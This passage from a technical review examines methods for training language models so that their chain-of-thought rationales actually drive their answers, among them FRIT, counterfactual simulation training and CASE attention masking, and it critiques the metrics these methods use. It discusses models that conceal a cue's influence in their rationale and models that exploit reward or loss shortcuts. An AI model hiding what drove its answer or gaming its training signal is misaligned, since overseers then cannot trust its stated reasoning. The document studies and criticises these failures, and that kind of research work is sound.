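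Here γ is the required margin and s is +1 if the unit supports the class or −1 if it opposes it. With γ = 1, if removing a supporting unit lowers the score by 0.3, the penalty is 0.7, and if it lowers the score by 1 or more, the penalty is zero. Unlike CSR's divergence, the sensitivity term stops rewarding change once the score has moved far enough, and it requires the score to move in the right direction. Its gradient with respect to the score change also stays constant and nonzero when the model does not respond at all.

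Huynh and colleagues tested this on 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain. The standard pain score for these frames is a fixed combination of six action units, so it is known in advance which units should matter. Agreement is the overlap between these six units and the ones the model relied on. Sensitivity and invariance are the shares of interventions that had the desired result. AUC measures how well the system detects pain, and guessing would score 0.5.

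| Training | Agreement | Sensitivity | Invariance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither faithfulness term | 0.081 | 0.431 | 0.607 | 0.828 |
| Both terms, invariance weight 2 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.318 | 0.789 |
| Both terms, invariance weight 8 | 0.569 | 0.589 | 0.911 | 0.794 |

With a low invariance weight of 2, the model came to rely on the right units but also reacted more to irrelevant ones than it had without faithfulness training. Raising the weight to 8 fixed this but reduced sensitivity somewhat. These results illustrate the risk of a one-sided objective, since the middle row would have looked best if only sensitivity had been measured.

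The objective enforces whatever graph the developers supply. When Huynh and colleagues shuffled the links between emotions and action units before training, the model's agreement was higher with the shuffled graph (0.71) than with the original (0.44). Only 24% of the action units the model relied on were present in the faces when the graph was learned from noisy labels, compared with 59% when the graph came from the established coding system for emotional expressions. CSR depends in the same way on its list of operators and its verifier.

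FACR intervenes on numbers inside the system, not on written text, so its results do not carry over directly to rationales. The researchers also attached a small language model that writes an explanation from those numbers. After ordinary training, when an action unit was removed, the model dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. Suppressing the name of any unit whose number was low made the explanations much more responsive. The explanation is then faithful in the sense that it reports what drove the prediction, but the stated emotion comes from the classifier, so editing the explanation would not change it.

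The two-sided idea should still work for text. FRODO's margin loss has the same form as the sensitivity term, with the gap in log-probability of the original answer in place of Δ. A developer could add a penalty equal to the square of this gap after a harmless paraphrase of the rationale. Suppose one model's probability for the original answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after either a broken rationale or a paraphrase, while a second model's falls by the same amount after the broken rationale but stays at 0.9 after the paraphrase. CSR's term is 1.76 for both models, and the sensitivity loss with a margin of 1 is zero for both. The added penalty is 4.83 for the first model and zero for the second. The penalty would not detect a model that answers from the question and changes its answer whenever it detects a false equation, because a paraphrase contains none. Counterfactual rationales on questions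 with several possible answers are a better check for that, because the model must give the particular answer that the rationale supports.

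## Preferring or rewarding rationales that the answer relies on

The objectives in the last two sections train a model to respond to whatever rationale it has. A model could also become more faithful by writing rationales that its answers rely on. FRODO's DPO stage changes what the model writes, but it trains the model to prefer correct rationales over counterfactual or irrelevant ones without checking whether the answer relies on them. FRIT, by Swaroop and colleagues, checks this for the model's own steps. It assembles a rationale in which every step passed the check, then uses DPO to make such rationales more likely.

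### FRIT's three algorithms

1. *Replacement.* FRIT takes one step of a rationale and searches 350,000 stored facts, most of them from Wikidata and the rest simple arithmetic. It finds the cluster of facts closest in meaning to the step, picks one of middling similarity from that cluster, and has a language model rewrite it in the style of the step. In one example from the rewriting prompt, a sentence about researchers who will analyze samples tomorrow becomes "Tomorrow, the Moon will orbit the Earth."
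2. *Importance test.* FRIT puts the replacement in place of the step, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue to a new answer. If the answer differs from the original one, the step counts as important.
3. *Repair.* Starting with the first step, FRIT keeps each step that passes the importance test. If a step fails, FRIT deletes it and everything after it, and the model writes the rest again until it reaches the original answer. FRIT then tests the new step in that position and continues until every step has passed.

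The repaired rationale becomes the preferred output for DPO. The dispreferred output is the original rationale with one randomly chosen step replaced by an unrelated fact. Both end in the model's original answer, even if that answer is wrong. Mistral-7B solves only about a third of GSM8K problems, so many of its preferred rationales probably support wrong answers.

Swaroop and colleagues train in three rounds. In each round they draw 480 prompts at random from the training sets of five benchmarks, build one preference pair per prompt, and run DPO over the pairs once. With five pairs per batch, that makes 96 weight updates per round and 288 in total.

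### One problem from start to finish

One worked example in FRIT's prompt asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with 3 and Bob gives her 2 more. The rationale has three steps, which are that Alice starts with 3 apples, that Bob gives her 2 more, and that 3 plus 2 is 5. The model's reactions below are invented.

FRIT replaces the first step with "Eight minus two gives six." The model continues, finds the 3 and the 2 in the question, and still answers 5, so the step fails. FRIT deletes the whole rationale, and the model writes a new one with a single step, "Alice has 3 + 2 = 5 apples in total." FRIT replaces this with "Alice has 8 − 2 = 6 apples in total." Now the model answers 6, so the step passes and the repair is finished. The preferred output is the single step with the answer 5. The dispreferred output could be:

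- Alice starts with 3 apples.
- Eight minus two gives six.
- Adding 3 and 2 gives 5.
- Answer: 5

Steps that repeat the question tend to fail because the model can get the same information from the question itself. Repair should therefore favor rationales that go straight to the calculation. However, training had an inconsistent effect on length. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's rationales shrank from 5.74 to 5.53 steps, while Mistral-7B's grew from 4.72 to 4.79.

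### Which gains exceed the noise

Swaroop and colleagues evaluated the models with the same importance test. The score is the average percentage of steps that pass, shown with standard errors over four runs. The last column is the gain divided by its standard error, assuming the scores before and after training are independent.

| Model and data | Before | After | Gain / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
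| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 84.7 ± 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9 ± 2.6 | 33.6 ± 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 26.9 ± 3.1 | 27.3 ± 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6 ± 4.6 | 41.1 ± 2.4 | 0.3 |

Only Mistral's gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than the noise. The older version of the score, which leaves later steps unchanged, also rose in all six cases, but by at most 1.4 standard errors. Rises in all twelve comparisons suggest some real effect, though the two scores are not independent because they come from the same models. The four runs also seem to be repeated evaluations of one trained model. If so, the standard errors don't measure how much the result would vary across training runs.

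The researchers report no control for sampling variation, so some steps may pass the test by chance. This matters more for the training data than for the scores, because repair repeats the test until a step passes. Suppose a model can answer a question without any rationale, but its sampled answers differ from the original 20% of the time. Each step then has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and repair finds one that passes after five attempts on average. The preferred rationale ends up made of steps that passed by chance. It would be better to sample several continuations from the original step and several from its replacement, and keep the step only if the answer changes much more often after the replacement.

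The importance test also counts any change of answer, including one caused by confusion. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted a change only when the new answer was the one the altered step implied, and they found that the stronger of their two models relied more on its stated steps. FRIT's test gives the weaker of its two models the higher score, which fits the suspicion that some of Mistral's score comes from confusion, though the models and tasks differ. FRIT can't apply the stricter criterion because the unrelated facts it uses imply no particular answer.

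Replacing a step can also change how the model solves the problem. Kang (2026), in a master's report, found cases in which the intervention altered the causal relations it was meant to test. In the apple problem, the model may use its first step when it is intact and go back to the question only when the step looks wrong. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) introduces *interventional step credit*, which avoids inserting strange text by intervening on the model's parameters instead. It estimates a step's importance from the change in the model's confidence in its answer.

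### What FRIT's pairs teach

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that FRIT teaches models to prefer causally consistent reasoning. But only the dispreferred member of each pair contains an unrelated fact, so a model can lower the DPO loss by making such facts less likely, although it would hardly ever have written one. If the log-probability of "Eight minus two gives six" in the middle of the apple rationale falls from −25 to −45, then with Mistral's β of 0.1, the score of the dispreferred output falls by 2 and the loss on the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.13, while the rationales that the model actually writes could stay the same.

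The model can also lower the DPO loss by becoming less likely to continue to its original answer after an unrelated fact, because the dispreferred output includes that continuation. FRIT's importance test inserts the same kind of fact and counts a changed answer as a success. Training may therefore have made the model worse at recovering from a stray sentence, which would raise its score even if its answers depend on its own rationales no more than before.

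To test whether repair matters, one could run DPO with the unrepaired original as the preferred output and the same corrupted copy as the dispreferred one. If the score rose as much as it does with repaired rationales, the repair contributed nothing. A second comparison would keep the repaired rationale as the preferred output and use the original, with its failed steps and no inserted fact, as the dispreferred one. The pair would then differ mainly in whether the steps passed the test, which is what FRIT is meant to teach. Swaroop and colleagues report neither comparison.

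### Why the labels go stale

FRIT's preference labels can become outdated during training because they depend on the model's behavior, unlike an annotator's preference for a polite reply over a rude one. For example, the step "Alice has 3 + 2 = 5 apples in total" counts as important because the model answered 6 when FRIT replaced it. After some updates, the model might disregard the replacement and answer 5, and the preferred rationale would then contain a step that no longer passes the importance test. Swaroop and colleagues call this faithfulness drift. They rebuild all pairs at the start of each round, so no label is more than 96 updates old, but they did not measure how quickly labels become outdated. One could measure this by rerunning the importance test on the preferred rationales at the end of a round and counting the steps that still pass. A rerun before any training is also needed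 as a baseline, since some steps passed by luck and would fail a second time even with unchanged weights.

A reinforcement-learning version could test each rationale as soon as the model writes it, but this would take a lot of compute. If GRPO samples eight outputs per question, at 5.7 steps per output, the test would need about 46 extra continuations per question.

### GRPO against DPO without a measure of reliance

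*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares the two algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. DPO used about 1,200 ready-made preference pairs for GSM8K problems. GRPO used a similar number of problems, with four outputs per problem and four reward functions. These reward the required output format, near matches to it, a correct answer, and consistent numerical reasoning within the rationale. None of them tests whether the answer depends on the rationale.

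The evaluation doesn't test this either. It used 200 GSM8K questions and five metrics, three of which measure accuracy and agreement between repeated samples. The two faithfulness metrics are an entailment score, which estimates whether the model's reasoning implies the reference solution, and a rating of coherence and correctness by Gemma 3 27B. A model that determined its answer first and then wrote out the textbook solution would do well on both.

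| Model and method | Accuracy | Entailment | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, DPO | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 0.250 | 0.476 | 0.120 |
| 14B, DPO | 0.740 | 0.314 | 0.576 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.748 |

At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.177 higher than DPO on entailment and 0.172 higher on Gemma's rating, with almost equal accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that GRPO produces reasoning that reflects the model's internal decision process more faithfully. Their results don't support this, because none of the metrics measures that process or the effect of changing the rationale. The entailment score is also a doubtful measure of reasoning, since it hardly rose from the smallest model to the largest, although accuracy more than doubled with DPO and tripled with GRPO.

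Accuracy changed unevenly with model size. With three billion parameters, it was 0.055 for GRPO, or 11 questions out of 200, and 0.165 for DPO. With seven billion, it was 0.720 for GRPO and 0.435 for DPO. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the collapse at three billion to using the same training settings for every size. They report no scores for the untrained models, so it isn't clear whether either algorithm improved anything. Only GRPO had a checker for correct answers, so its lead at 14 billion could come from the checker rather than the algorithm.

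### Counterfactual questions with the rationale left alone

"Counterfactual" in the name of a training method can refer to the questions the model is trained on rather than to its rationale. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer hypothetical questions. In their main puzzle, Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. If Anna gets 2, Bill 7 and Dave 5, Dave is not happy. The counterfactual question asks whether Dave would be happy if Anna were happy regardless of how many candies she got, and the answer is yes.

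One variant uses SFT on correct answers to both kinds of question. Another samples several outputs from the model, extracts the yes or no from each, and uses DPO to prefer the correct ones. A third, also using DPO, puts both questions into one dialogue and prefers pairs of answers that get the causal relationship right. In this example, the correct relationship is that Anna's happiness would have been enough to make Dave happy. Both DPO variants base the preference only on the extracted answers, so an output that reaches "yes" by miscounting Dave's candies is preferred as much as one with a sound argument. Nothing in the method makes an answer depend on its argument.

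The reported results also measure whether answers are correct. Across three problems (breast cancer treatment, fault detection in power lines and GSM8K), training on both kinds of question cut the error rate on the trained cause and effect to between 0.42 and 0.53 times the untrained model's. On questions about the same cause but a different effect, the error rate rose to 1.17 times the untrained model's with SFT, 1.62 times with DPO on single answers and 2.04 times with DPO on paired answers. The trained models had evidently not learned a general way of reasoning about hypothetical changes.

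### When the reward requires the rationale and answer to agree

A reward can take the rationale into account by crediting only answers that agree with it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They call a rationale faithful if another language model judges that its conclusion matches the final answer. This is weaker than requiring the answer to depend on the rationale, since a post-hoc rationale that argues for the chosen answer easily qualifies.

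They first trained the model with GRPO and an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the right format alone. Accuracy rose during training, but the rationales generally became less consistent with the answers. Han and colleagues saw a similar decline on RFEval after reinforcement learning. The results of Mohammadi and colleagues seem to show the opposite only because their metrics give good solutions higher scores.

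To make the model resist misleading text, Zhao and colleagues altered 40% of the training prompts, split into four equal groups. Two groups included a correct or an incorrect caption for the image, and the other two started the model's rationale with a correct or an incorrect statement. This made the model much more robust to wrong captions, but less so to wrong openings, and consistency still declined. The researchers then rewarded the model only when the answer was correct and the rationale agreed with it. This preserved consistency, but combined with the altered prompts it made training collapse onto an easy strategy, in which the model followed the correct captions and openings without learning to tell correct text from misleading text.

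The reward probably explains much of the collapse. Suppose an image shows a bus facing right and the rationale opens with the false claim that it faces left. Under the ordinary reward, a model could continue that argument, answer "right", and earn 1. The stricter reward gives no credit for that answer unless the model also contradicts its opening in writing, which these models seldom did. When the opening is correct, the model only needs to repeat it. Most of the reward that the model can easily get therefore comes from prompts with correct help, which teaches it to trust whatever text it receives.

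Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reward can't produce both robustness and consistency unless the starting model can already tell valid text from invalid text. Rewarding the model for openly rejecting a false opening might help, but only if it sometimes does so before training, because GRPO can't reinforce behavior that never appears in its samples. Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data, so any single run of such an experiment is weak evidence.

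### Rewarding rationales that help predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a rationale if it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a different question. In their main setting the original question X includes a cue, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the altered question Xc is the same question without the cue. The model writes a rationale R and an answer Y for X, and answers Xc with Yc. A second language model, the simulator g, then tries to predict Yc with and without the rationale:

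prediction with the rationale = g(X, R, Y, Xc)

prediction without it = g(X, Y, Xc)

The rationale counts as faithful if the simulator's prediction with it equals Yc. Its weight in training also depends on whether the prediction without it was right, so a rationale that helps or misleads the simulator can be weighted differently from one that does neither. Stating the answer in the rationale doesn't help, because the simulator is already given Y and has to predict Yc.

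If a rationale is unfaithful, the model rewrites it so that it openly says the cue influenced the answer. The model makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. If 80% of the original rationales are faithful and rewriting fixes 90% of the others, 98% of the questions have a faithful example R⁺ for training. The unfaithful rationale, R⁻, serves as a negative example:

L = −w · log P(R⁺, Y⁺ | X) − 0.4 · w · log(1 − P(R⁻, Y⁻ | X) + ε)

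Here w is the weight and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. As printed, the second term would have almost no effect, because the probability of a whole rationale is tiny. A 200-token rationale with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Losses of this kind are usually computed token by token, and a reimplementation should probably do the same.

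As in FRIT, the labels can become outdated as the model trains, because they depend on its answers to Xc. Hase and Potts therefore rebuild the data before each of up to six rounds. To keep those answers stable, they also add many of the altered questions to the training set, paired with the model's own answers.

One of their examples is a question about whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut. When the user adds that they think the answer is no, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, says "no", but without this remark it says "yes". Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its rationale but did not admit that it had influenced the answer. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, then stated, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The answer was still "no", but the simulator could now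 predict that the model would say "yes" without the user's remark.

The tests use the G-mean, which combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone:

G-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

With gpt-oss-120b, training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a set of logical entailment problems, detection rose from 12% to 87% with less than 3% false alarms. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of about 57 points, above the 48-point maximum, so they may come from a different run or average. Predictions without the rationale barely changed, which shows that the gains came from the rationales. Training worked much better than instructing the models to write faithful rationales or raising their reasoning effort.

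Rewriting was also faster than pure reinforcement learning with the same reward. On MMLU, a broad set of knowledge questions, it reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten. On cues absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average rationale from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133.

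The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote a related question to serve as the altered one, for instance by asking for the least where the original asks for the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on SNLI and not at all on MMLU. On two other datasets it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict even without the rationale. Gains were also small on cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 53% to 57% on these cues and from 34% to 72% on cues that favor an option. Training on cues did not improve results on the generated questions, and training on the generated questions did not improve results on cues, so a developer would need training data for each kind of influence that the rationale should reveal.

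Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training lets the model rely on the cue as long as its rationale makes this clear. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish objectives that change a model's descriptions to fit its behavior from objectives that change its behavior to fit its descriptions. Counterfactual simulation training belongs to the first group. Objectives such as FRODO's counterfactual loss are closer to the second, because they make the answer follow the rationale.

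A model can meet either aim without the other. Suppose the user's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument that the donut doesn't matter, and that argument leads it to answer "no". Replacing the argument with one for "yes" would change the answer, so the model does well on the controlled indirect effect. The simulator would still fail, because it couldn't tell from the argument that the model would have said "yes" without the user's remark. Another model might admit to deferring to the user, and earn the reward, yet answer "no" whatever rationale an experimenter inserted. Simulation training is useful for finding out what influenced an answer, but a gain in G-mean is not evidence that the answer depends on the rationale.

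## Weakening the direct path from question to answer

A model can respond strongly to its rationale and still take part of its answer straight from the question. Llama-3.1-8B, which follows almost any rationale on ARC-Easy, also changes 36% of its answers there when only the question changes. Raising the indirect effect therefore doesn't guarantee a low direct effect, and most of the objectives described so far let the model see the question while it answers. Basu and Chakraborty found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, when writing its final answers to GSM8K problems, directed on average 71% of its attention to the question and 29% to the rationale. They used only 15 problems, and attention is only a rough measure of influence, but the direct path is clearly available to the model.

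### CASE's four kinds of training example

Wang and colleagues designed CASE, published in July 2026, to strengthen the indirect path and weaken the direct one in a single model. They call a model faithful if

p(Y | X, R) = p(Y | R)

so that the question makes no further difference to the answer once the rationale is fixed. The question still matters, but only through the rationale that the model writes in response to it. One could enforce this from the start by never showing the question to the model while it learns to answer. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the training data label the answer, while many different rationales can be valid. A model under that pressure might write rationales that simply give the answer away.

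CASE instead fine-tunes on four kinds of example:

| Example | Question | Rationale | Target answer | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | Correct | Correct | Rationale and answer |
| Counterfactual rationale | Original | Argues for a wrong answer | That wrong answer | Answer |
| Misleading question | Original plus a false cue | Correct | Correct | Answer |
| Empty question | Removed | Correct | Correct | Answer |

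Suppose the question is which gas plants take in. The first, normal example has a rationale about photosynthesis and the answer "carbon dioxide". In the second, the rationale is an argument that plants breathe in oxygen, and the target is "oxygen". In the third, the question ends with "An MIT professor believes the answer is nitrogen", but the rationale about photosynthesis and the answer "carbon dioxide" stay. The fourth keeps that rationale and answer but cuts the question down to the list of gases. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the losses on the four examples.

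Three of the four examples train only the answer tokens, because training the rationale tokens as well could teach the wrong thing. As in SCOTT, training the rationale in the second example would teach the model to argue for wrong answers. In the fourth, it would teach the model to write about photosynthesis when it sees a list of gases and no question. In the third, however, it would teach the model to reason soundly despite the professor's opinion, which most developers would welcome. CASE does not train this rationale, so its added losses do not stop a cue from biasing the rationale. A model that writes a one-sided argument for nitrogen and then answers "nitrogen" is faithful by CASE's definition.

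The rationales come from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and seem better than those in the older work. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check 500 counterfactual rationales per benchmark, and it judged that at least 99.6% supported their wrong answer. A rationale that explicitly states its answer would also pass this check. As with FRODO, the model can satisfy all three answer-only losses by copying the rationale's conclusion. The empty question especially encourages copying because it leaves the model little else to read.

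### What the losses have to do with mutual information

Wang and colleagues link each of the three added losses to a mutual-information quantity. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the entropy H measures the uncertainty itself. For the empty-question loss the quantity is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

which is the reduction in uncertainty about the answer from reading the rationale. Let L_empty be the model's average loss on the empty-question examples. This loss equals H(Y | R) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true answer distribution and the model's. A divergence is never negative, so L_empty is at least H(Y | R), and therefore

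I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L_empty

With four equally likely options, the answer's entropy H(Y) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If training reduces the loss to 0.10 nats, the rationale must carry at least 1.29 nats of information about the answer.

Training raises the right-hand side of this inequality but can't raise the left-hand side, which depends only on the rationales in the training set. The derivation shows that the loss trains the model to use information already in DeepSeek-V3.2's rationales, but not that the model's own rationales will contain as much.

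The counterfactual loss relates to I(R; Y | X), the information that the rationale R adds about the answer Y once the question X is known. In ordinary training data each question has only one answer, so the rationale adds no information and this quantity is zero. Adding a second rationale with a different answer to each question raises the uncertainty about the answer given the question to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that ignores the rationale therefore has an average loss of at least 0.69 per example, or a total of 1.39 on a counterfactual pair.

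The misleading-question loss is meant to reduce I(Y; X | R), the information that the question adds about the answer once the rationale is known. This is at most the average divergence between the answer distributions that two different questions produce with the same rationale. CASE trains the model towards the same answer with and without the professor's opinion, which makes the two distributions similar without computing the divergence. If the opinion lowers the probability of "carbon dioxide" from 0.95 to 0.40 and one other option gets the rest, the divergence is 0.70, and it falls to zero once both probabilities are 0.95. But the two questions in each training pair differ by one sentence of a fixed form, so the loss gives little direct control over other ways a question can influence the answer.

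### Hiding the question at answer time

After training, CASE also restricts the answer's attention to the question. The model can still attend to the question while it writes its rationale. When the model begins the answer, CASE sets the attention scores from answer tokens to question tokens to minus infinity in every layer, which makes those attention weights exactly zero. The answer tokens can still attend to the rationale and, on multiple-choice tasks, the answer options. In true/false tasks, the question contains the statement that the model has to judge, so CASE masks only 80% of the question tokens.

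Wang and colleagues prove that, once the network's activations at the rationale tokens are fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer, which follows directly from the mask. But those activations may still carry information from the question that isn't in the written words, a problem KL-DE shares. Wang and colleagues count this information as part of the path through the rationale, although a person reading the text can't see it. The mask also leaves the activations at the answer options readable, and because the options normally come after the question, those activations can also carry information about it.

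The researchers tested the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 test questions per dataset, where the last column is the geometric mean of the four scores:

| Data and version | CIE | CDE | Filler tokens | Early answering | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, neither | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.165 |
| ARC-Easy, training alone | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
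| ARC-Easy, mask alone | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.627 |
| ARC-Easy, both | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.646 |
| StrategyQA, neither | 0.612 | 0.382 | 0.708 | 0.324 | 0.543 |
| StrategyQA, training alone | 0.992 | 0.226 | 0.326 | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| StrategyQA, mask alone | 0.636 | 0.470 | 0.706 | 0.588 | 0.612 |
| StrategyQA, both | 0.834 | 0.480 | 0.930 | 0.679 | 0.723 |

Training alone made the model follow its rationale more closely and depend less on the question, raising the CIE and lowering the CDE in all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets. It did much less to make the model need its rationale. The model's filler-token score on ARC-Easy rose only from 0.042 to 0.078, and the score fell in eight of the twelve combinations. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, it fell from 0.542 to 0.044. The dots may have merely confused the untrained model and inflated its score,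 which would explain some of that drop. Every training example contains a rationale, so none of the losses penalises the model for being able to answer without one.

### How much of the gain the mask guarantees

The mask raised the filler-token score on ARC-Easy from 0.042 to 0.610 without any change to the model's weights. The test normally replaces the rationale with dots but leaves the question readable, so it measures whether the model can answer from the question. Under the mask, the answer tokens can't read the question either, which leaves them with little but the options. A model that guessed among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time, so a high score follows almost entirely from the mask. The mask also explains much of the rise in the early-answering score, since a rationale cut off at its start leaves the model equally uninformed.

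In the combined score, the mask alone accounts for 0.462 of the total gain of 0.481 on ARC-Easy. The result still has value, because a model deployed with the mask does depend on what comes after the question. But the filler-token score can't show that the model learned anything or that its answer depends on the words of the rationale. It is more informative that accuracy on ARC-Easy hardly changed under the mask, since this means the rationale and the options together contained enough information to answer the question.

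With the mask alone, 39% of answers still did not change when dots replaced the rationale, more than the 25% expected from guessing. The options alone may give away some answers. The dots might also carry information about the question, because CASE's mask covers only the answer tokens and the dots can attend to the question. Evidence on this is mixed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler, such as digits of pi, can raise a model's accuracy. But most of the gain remained when a mask stopped the filler from attending to earlier text, so storing the question was not the main way the filler helped in those experiments.

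The CDE results are less predictable. In this test the old rationale follows a new question, and the network recomputes its activations at the rationale tokens with access to the new question. If those activations carried much of the new question into the answer, the CDE would stay high despite the mask. With training and mask together it was 0.002 on ARC-Easy, or one changed answer in 500. At least on school science questions, the leak through the rationale tokens seems small when the question and the rationale disagree, though the test doesn't rule out a leak when they agree.

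A stricter alternative is to delete the question before the model answers, so that it reads only the text of the rationale and the options. Wang and colleagues tried this with the trained Llama model on ARC-Easy. Accuracy was 93.8%, against 94.4% with the mask, which suggests that the model could answer almost as well from the text alone. But the faithfulness scores were much worse, with a filler-token score of 0.374 and a CDE of 0.202. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in faithfulness to the activations that deletion discards.

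That explanation doesn't fit the CDE. If the question is gone and the rationale stays the same, changing the question can't change the answer, except through different options or random sampling. Both were also present with the mask, where the CDE was 0.002. The filler-token scores are also puzzling. Deletion leaves the model with less information than the mask does, so it should change more answers, but it changed fewer. The tests may have handled the question differently in the two settings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this comparison is weak support for preferring the mask to deletion.

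### StrategyQA, where hiding the question raised the direct effect

On StrategyQA, CASE worsened the CDE for two of the three models, raising it from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen3-8B. For the third, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, CASE lowered it from 0.224 to 0.178, but training without the mask lowered it further, to 0.082. The mask caused the worse results in all three cases.

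Wang and colleagues varied the share of the question that they hid from the trained Llama model:

| Question tokens hidden | CIE | CDE | Filler tokens | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.992 | 0.226 | 0.326 | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.966 | 0.178 | 0.415 | 0.539 |
| 50% | 0.918 | 0.294 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| 80% | 0.834 | 0.480 | 0.930 | 0.723 |
| 100% | 0.746 | 0.650 | 0.950 | 0.654 |

Once more than 10% of the question was hidden, hiding more generally made the model less responsive to a counterfactual rationale and more responsive to a changed question, which is the opposite of the aim. The combined score still improved until about 70% was hidden because the filler-token and early-answering scores rose, which masking would cause anyway. The 80% row is identical to the main StrategyQA result, so the researchers seem to have chosen the masking rate using the same questions on which they reported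 that result.

They attribute the decline to rationales not stating the answer. In the albatross example, a rationale may establish that the bird's range exceeds the distance from Bucharest to New York. The answer is then "true" if the question was whether the bird could make the trip without resting, but "false" if the question was whether it would need to rest. Unless the rationale ends by answering the question, the model needs the question to choose between the two. A CDE of zero is also the wrong target on such tasks, because the model should change its answer when the question is reversed while the rationale stays the same.

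This doesn't fully explain a CDE of 0.650 with the whole question hidden. Two independent guesses between "true" and "false" from the same distribution differ at most half the time. Either many outputs were neither "true" nor "false", or information about the new question reached the answer through the activations at the rationale tokens. Counting invalid answers separately would help distinguish these explanations.

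### Four changes to the GRPO update

Jia and colleagues let the model see the question when it answers, but change how it learns from rewards. All four of their variants keep GRPO's sampling, rewards and advantages and alter only the update pass, which recomputes the probability of every sampled token and adjusts the weights. The trained model runs normally, so any improvement in the tests has to come from the weights, unlike the gains from CASE's mask.

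The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to question tokens during the update pass, so the model learns to make a rewarded answer likely given the rationale. The drawback is that the update uses different probabilities from sampling, where answer tokens can attend to the question. For example, an answer sampled with probability 0.95 might have a probability of only 0.30 given the rationale alone, and the update uses 0.30.

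The *gradient mask* avoids this by leaving the computation unchanged and blocking only the learning signal that would flow back through attention from answer to question. Training then neither directly strengthens this link nor weakens it, so a model that already computes its answer directly from the question can keep doing so. The printed formula blocks the signal only through the attention scores, but the summary of the methods also lists the values (the content that attention passes along), so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose which version to follow.

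The third variant, *CoT Gradient*, restricts which tokens can change the weights. A linear layer turns the activation h_t at each token t into an output W·h_t + b, and the gradient for W is a sum over tokens:

gradient for W = sum over t of δ_t · h_tᵀ

Here δ_t is the learning signal that arrives at token t. CoT Gradient keeps only the terms for rationale tokens. With 40 question tokens, 200 rationale tokens and 10 answer tokens, 200 of the 250 terms remain. The loss on the answer can still change W, but only through the signal that travels back through attention to the rationale tokens. Since every token uses the same W, any update to W also affects how the model reads questions and writes answers.

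The last variant, FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training), blocks nothing. It computes the small change to the activations at the question tokens that would increase the loss most,

change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

and runs the update with the activations altered in this way. The question becomes a less reliable source, so the model should learn to depend on it less. But the rationale tokens also read the altered question, so FACT disturbs the path from question to rationale along with the direct one.

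### Shortcuts that moved into the rationale

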